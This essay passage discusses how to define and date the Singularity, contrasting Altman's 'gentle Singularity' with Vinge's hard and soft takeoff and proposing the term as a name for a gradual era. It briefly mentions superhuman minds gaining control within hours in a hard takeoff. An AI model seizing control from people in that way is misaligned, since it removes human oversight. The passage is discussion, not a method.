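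Altman's gentle Singularity is especially hard to date. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if it begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, each new AI ability can count as another sign that it has arrived. Anyone who believes in this version should be able to describe what a year without it would look like. In such a year, progress on Epoch AI's index might slow, or the share of research that AI does might fall.

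In 2003 Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which superhuman minds gain control within a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. People would probably notice a hard takeoff, though they might not have time to discuss what to call it. A soft takeoff would be more like the Industrial Revolution. Historians disagree about when that started, and hardly anyone knew at the time that it had, but the name is still useful because machines and fossil fuels changed how people worked and lived.

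The Singularity could be a name of the same kind, for the period in which minds greater than human ones gradually take over from people in making progress. This would keep what Vinge called the essence of the idea but give up the sharp boundary that made him compare it to a black hole. People might not even lose the ability to foresee what comes next. Altman does not think his proposed limit has to be permanent, because he expects people to become smarter too. If they did, and the limit rose only as fast as their understanding, machines could keep improving without ever getting too far ahead for people to make useful predictions.
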